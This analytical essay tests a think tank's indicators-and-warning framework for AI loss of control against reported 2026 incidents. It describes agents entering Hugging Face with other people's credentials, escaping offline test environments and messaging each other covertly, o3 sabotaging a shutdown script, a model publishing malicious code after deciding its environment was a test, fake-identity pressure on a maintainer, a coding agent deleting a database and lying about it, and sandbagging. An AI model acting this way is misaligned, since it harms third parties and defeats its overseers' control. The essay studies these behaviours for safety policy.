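The incidents of summer 2026 were hard to interpret partly because governments and companies had not agreed in advance what would count as a serious sign. Military analysts handle this problem by tracking a fixed list of indicators, a method called Indications and Warning that Cynthia Grabo described in the 1970s. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, adapts the method to AI. It came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the events of that summer can be used to test its framework.

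### Seven indicators of losing control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. In their terms, an indicator is a behaviour that would suggest a system is heading towards loss of control, whether or not anyone has seen it. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. In military warning, setting up field hospitals near a border is an indicator, and a satellite photograph of one is an indication.

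| Indicator | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing an unintended goal while appearing to comply | Complying during training to keep old preferences outside it |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or pressuring operators | Inventing people to persuade a software maintainer |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs | GPT-4 telling a hired worker that it had poor eyesight |
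| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaging a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, money or permissions without approval | Agents using other people's credentials to enter Hugging Face |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal learned in training | A game-playing agent running to the end of a level and ignoring the coins it was meant to collect |
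| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned in use | A chatbot becoming less truthful after months of user feedback (hypothetical) |

### What level 2026 would get

The framework also has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level.

| Level | Main conditions | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | Exceeded |
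| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Exceeded |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator | Met |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency or sophistication | Met |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Partly met |
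| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures fail, harm at scale | Not met |

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) itself chose a lower level. Its report *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, put three sets of incidents at Level 2. The first was the Hugging Face attack. In the second, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In the third, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by using fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

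IST's analysts based their rating on the fact that the incidents affected real systems and shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. But they found two indicators in the Hugging Face case and three in the British one. The scale lists two indicators in one system under Level 3 and three in one case under Level 4. Their rating is therefore hard to reconcile with their own scale, and Level 3 seems easier to defend.

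Whether the record justifies Level 4 depends partly on harm. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the real-world harm from the summer's incidents negligible and arguably zero. He thinks the incidents distracted people from a suspected Iranian cyberattack that nearly disrupted water supplies in parts of the United States.

Whether the world has reached Level 4 also depends on how one reads the scale, which does not make clear whether a case must meet all of that level's conditions or just one. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect this case with deception, self-preservation and scheming. If one condition is enough, the world had reached Level 4 before they published the scale. If all are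 necessary, someone has to decide how many incidents count as "widespread".

### Whether incident counts lag behind capability

The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, recorded over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The total for the year had passed 1,600 when Eastern Eye (2026) covered the project. Software developers posted most of the cases on the social network X, and the observatory thinks it misses many others.

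For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for screenshots and shared chats that seemed to show AI systems scheming or behaving in related ways, and scored each case on the strength of its evidence. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

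The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it misbehaves, and what share of cases someone notices and reports. If the 1.7-fold rise fairly measures growing attention, an increase of about 2.9-fold remains to be explained. A near-tripling in the use of AI agents could account for all of it without any change in how often models misbehave.

OpenAI now reports incidents even if they harmed nobody and are not part of a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). That is a sensible rule, but it means the number of disclosures can rise without an increase in incidents.

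Incident counts also lag behind capability, because a model must be able to misbehave in a new way before it does so, and someone must then recognise the incident and report it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases from June that OpenAI disclosed in mid-October. OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. For example, it discovered in September that a model had found a cryptocurrency wallet and made an unauthorised payment from it on 26 June.

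Legal reporting deadlines may also be too long. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report serious incidents, whereas emergency responders may need the information within hours. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days.

### Missing responses and missing speed

A warning scale is most useful if people know what to do at each level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their scale should help companies and governments agree on responses, but they leave specific measures for each level to later publications. In the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) *Q&A* (2026), they explain that Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. This suggests that most of the response should happen by Level 3. IST's Level 2 rating of the summer's incidents therefore gave governments little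 idea of how urgently to act.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) connects situations with responses more directly. If regaining control would be impossible, the only useful measures are those taken beforehand to limit what an AI system could attack. If it would be possible but extremely costly, responders should contain the system and neutralise the threat. The paper recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and measures that escalate in stages for an AI system that works against its operators. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence. Its scale separates the seriousness of an event from the number of reports about it, whereas IST's levels combine the two.

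IST's indicators also track how AI systems behave much more than how fast they improve. The main exception is recursive self-improvement, which IST treats as a possible future form of drift. If a company's models followed every instruction while making its research ten times as fast, the scale would put them at Level 0. Anthropic's decision in November that it had met its acceleration threshold would not have changed the level either.

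*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests indicators that could fill this gap, including how much code AI agents write by themselves and whether they can do research tasks that take people weeks. It considers most of a company's research automated when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers.

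Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. At the pace of AI progress in METR's latest estimate, a developer would therefore have to start preparing when a model had reached only about 1% of the dangerous level of capability, probably long before it misbehaved in any alarming way.

### A weekly council for weak signals

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, calls for a federal AI risks council in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). The council would meet every week to force decisions on incomplete evidence. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses, new capabilities and intelligence about Chinese developers.

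The council would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals and ask what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment listing the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps in knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would be responsible for acting on the assessment and could order more government tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would not require a new agency or law.

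A fixed weekly meeting would keep signals from going undiscussed for months. Making one official responsible would also address a common weakness of warning systems, in which many people know about a danger but nobody has to decide what to do.

But a council that looks for the worst plausible explanation every week will often find one. If it had a 5% chance each week of mistaking harmless signals for a serious threat, it would make that mistake two or three times a year on average, and would have only a 7% chance of getting through a year without one. That error rate would be acceptable if the usual response were another round of tests, but not if it were a halt to training.

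Easterly supports her proposal with the 11 September attacks, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. Someone had seen warning signs before each of them, but four disasters cannot show how often similar signs appear and no disaster follows. The council would also depend on companies volunteering evidence against their own interests, and on a White House willing to act. The administration in office in 2026 would probably have been hard to persuade.

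### Watching an enemy and watching a product

A military analyst watches an opponent who is trying to mislead them, as Egypt misled Israel in 1973. An AI company measuring its own model usually has no such opponent. Its main difficulties are saturated benchmarks, small samples and tests that differ from real work, and it can reduce these by testing more. It can run a model on the same task a thousand times and then change one detail, whereas an analyst cannot rerun an enemy's troop movements. A company that needs better evidence may therefore be able to get it sooner by spending more on measurement.

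Attack warning and AI monitoring also involve different uncertainties. In 1973 and 2022, governments could see the armies and disagreed mainly about whether their leaders would use them. With faster AI research, the capability itself is uncertain, and the pace can be dangerous even if the model has no hostile intentions. Something like intent matters more for loss of control, because a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that many experiments show only that a model can scheme when researchers encourage it to, not how often it would do so in normal use.

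Companies also have far better access than intelligence agencies, which depend on satellites, intercepted messages and spies. A company has its models' logs and often their written reasoning, but someone has to read and understand them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of a failure to do this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
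| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the store breaks down, but the people in charge do not understand the significance of the messages |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store, and agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
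| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert leads staff to the agents' activity |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to respond effectively after its staff first saw warning signs. Hugging Face, which had no access to the agents' reasoning, detected and contained the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By Ikani's measures for military warnings, OpenAI failed mainly in communication, because one team had seen the warning signs but the people who needed to know did not understand their importance.

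Military analysts can also study many past attacks and check how often the usual preparations for an invasion took place without one. Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system in the sense that IST means, so its researchers drew their indicators from laboratory findings, real incidents, discussions with experts and two crisis exercises. The researchers report that all seven behaviours have already occurred. If leading models show these behaviours whether or not they are heading towards a loss of control, seeing one is weak evidence that such a loss is coming. A change in a behaviour's frequency or sophistication would be more informative.

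Unlike military analysts, AI researchers can partly make up for this by creating their own test cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to deceive and then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. The deception survived, and some models became better at hiding it. Experiments like these can show how often a monitoring method catches a known problem, although a flaw that researchers deliberately introduce may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by itself.

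An attack also happens on a particular date, so people can tell afterwards whether the warning came in time. AI capability mostly grows gradually, so people can keep disagreeing about whether it has reached the dangerous point, and no date forces them to decide. However, acting somewhat late can still prevent part of the harm. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, argues that Indications and Warning was meant to warn that an opponent's posture has changed and that danger has become more likely, not to predict exactly when or how an attack would happen. This more modest aim suits AI quite well.

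The analysts' incentives also differ. An AI company's safety staff work for an organisation that will lose customers because of their warnings, which is not usually true of an intelligence officer who recommends mobilisation, and several of Anthropic's errors in judging its own acceleration made progress look slower or safer. Governments have a similar problem with the politicisation of intelligence, which Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects to continue even when analysts have AI to help them. A government can at least put its analysts in a separate agency, whereas OpenAI's new system for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour "remains internal and voluntary", according to an industry analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

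An AI company's greatest advantage is that it can stop what it is watching, whereas Israel could not halt the Egyptian army while analysts studied it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the main model involved and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman also said that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger run. A company can respond to an ambiguous sign by pausing for a few days while it investigates, but this works only if it understands the sign well enough to stop the right thing. After the outage in early July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and the agents soon found another way out.

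### Rivals that hide and models that notice tests

Lab monitoring becomes more like military warning when the evidence is hidden. A company can examine its own models but not a competitor's, and a government may know little about either. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that British and American government evaluators had no mechanism for tracking models that companies used only internally. States may also conceal military AI projects, or exaggerate them to frighten an opponent. Brenner lists classification, legal limits and data falsified by an adversary among the reasons governments will often lack the information to avoid surprise.

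In these cases, governments need to collect information from outside, including from satellite images of data centres, chip sales and human sources. Public evidence can also help. In September 2026, after new reports about its agents' activity on the internet, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry lacked standards for reporting misbehaviour. Gizmodo connects those reports with a group of outside researchers. But outsiders mostly see what reaches the open internet. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warned that policymakers and the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

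A company's own model can also hide evidence. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test resembles an army that stays in its barracks when a satellite passes over. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also describe sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. Repeating tests may then make the company more confident without making the result more accurate, because the model can recognise each repetition.

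A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real environment as a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay". It then concluded that its environment was staged and published the package anyway, and the package ran on 15 real systems. A model that has learned to expect tests may therefore do real damage.

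Companies can respond by monitoring activity that is harder to disguise than test answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to move data out. This kind of monitoring exposed OpenAI's agents when an alert flagged unusual activity involving login credentials. Monitoring real use also helps, since a model has less reason to treat ordinary work as a test. A very capable model might still disguise its network activity, so companies should be cautious about treating an absence of alerts as proof of safety.

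### Whether warnings are useful without a theory

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that warning signs are of little use to people who do not know what they mean. Its main example is Titan, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. The operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to the hull and told critics that these would warn it of problems. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. OceanGate did not treat this as an emergency, and the vessel imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

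Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in a similar position. Nobody has a mature theory of how an AI system's drives will change as it becomes more capable and gains new options, so nobody knows which measurements indicate danger. Optimists can always find a harmless explanation, such as the model playing a role. Engineers usually develop such a theory by studying failures, but if a superintelligent system failed, people might not survive to study what went wrong.

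Even without a complete theory of carbon fibre, OceanGate could have decided in advance to stop diving the Titan after any permanent change in the hull until someone had explained it. That rule would probably have saved the passengers. But OceanGate's director of marine operations had warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds, and a stopping rule doesn't help if the first clear sign comes that late.

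People have often acted successfully on signs they could not explain. Ships' surgeons learned that citrus fruit prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. However, they had many sick sailors to learn from, while researchers do not have many cases of loss of control. The argument is therefore strong against treating a few reassuring test results as evidence that a much more capable model will be safe. It is weaker against indicators of how fast capabilities are growing, because a company does not need to know how a model's drives will change to see that its safeguards will take longer to build than the next two models.

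Partial theories can also be useful. OpenAI's investigation found that its agents kept trying when a task seemed impossible, and that more reasoning effort led some of them to riskier methods. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. This suggests giving agents an acceptable way to give up and watching them more closely when they are stuck.

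OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their test environments during a training run that contributed to the main model. Staff could have used this increase as a warning before the July attack if they had been tracking it. They identified it only afterwards, with a monitor they had improved using lessons from the incident. Good indicators are easier to find after an incident, and the next incident may have a different cause. CNAS makes a related point about alignment research, which it thinks still needs new discoveries and cannot simply expand like an engineering project.

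### Which practices carry over

| Attack-warning practice | Use for AI |
|---|---|
| Choosing indicators in advance and judging them together | Carries over, but the list needs measures of speed as well as behaviour |
| Warning of greater danger without naming a date | Carries over well |
| Planning for what an opponent could do, even if its intent is unclear | Carries over, but capability is harder to measure than troops |
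| Bringing scattered reports to one group of analysts | Carries over, and could have helped OpenAI in May |
| Keeping analysts independent of those who bear the cost | Carries over, but probably requires people outside the company |
| Rehearsing the response | Carries over, and a company can also practise shutting systems down |
| Judging indicators by their record in past attacks | Does not yet carry over, though artificial cases can partly replace the record |
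| Taking a lack of visible preparations as reassurance | Does not carry over |

Lack of visible preparation is a poor guide to what an AI company is about to do. An invasion needs troops, fuel and hospitals near the border, which are hard to hide completely, but a company can start thousands more copies of a model on computers it already owns, and outsiders may see no change.

Military analysts also normally keep the signs they watch for secret, because an enemy that learns what they are can avoid showing them. AI companies have some reason to keep particular tests secret from their models, but less reason to keep the resulting warnings from each other, since an unsafe behaviour in one company's models may soon appear in another's. A shared list of incidents, with the number of runs examined and the date of each discovery, would help everyone judge whether a new sign was unusual.
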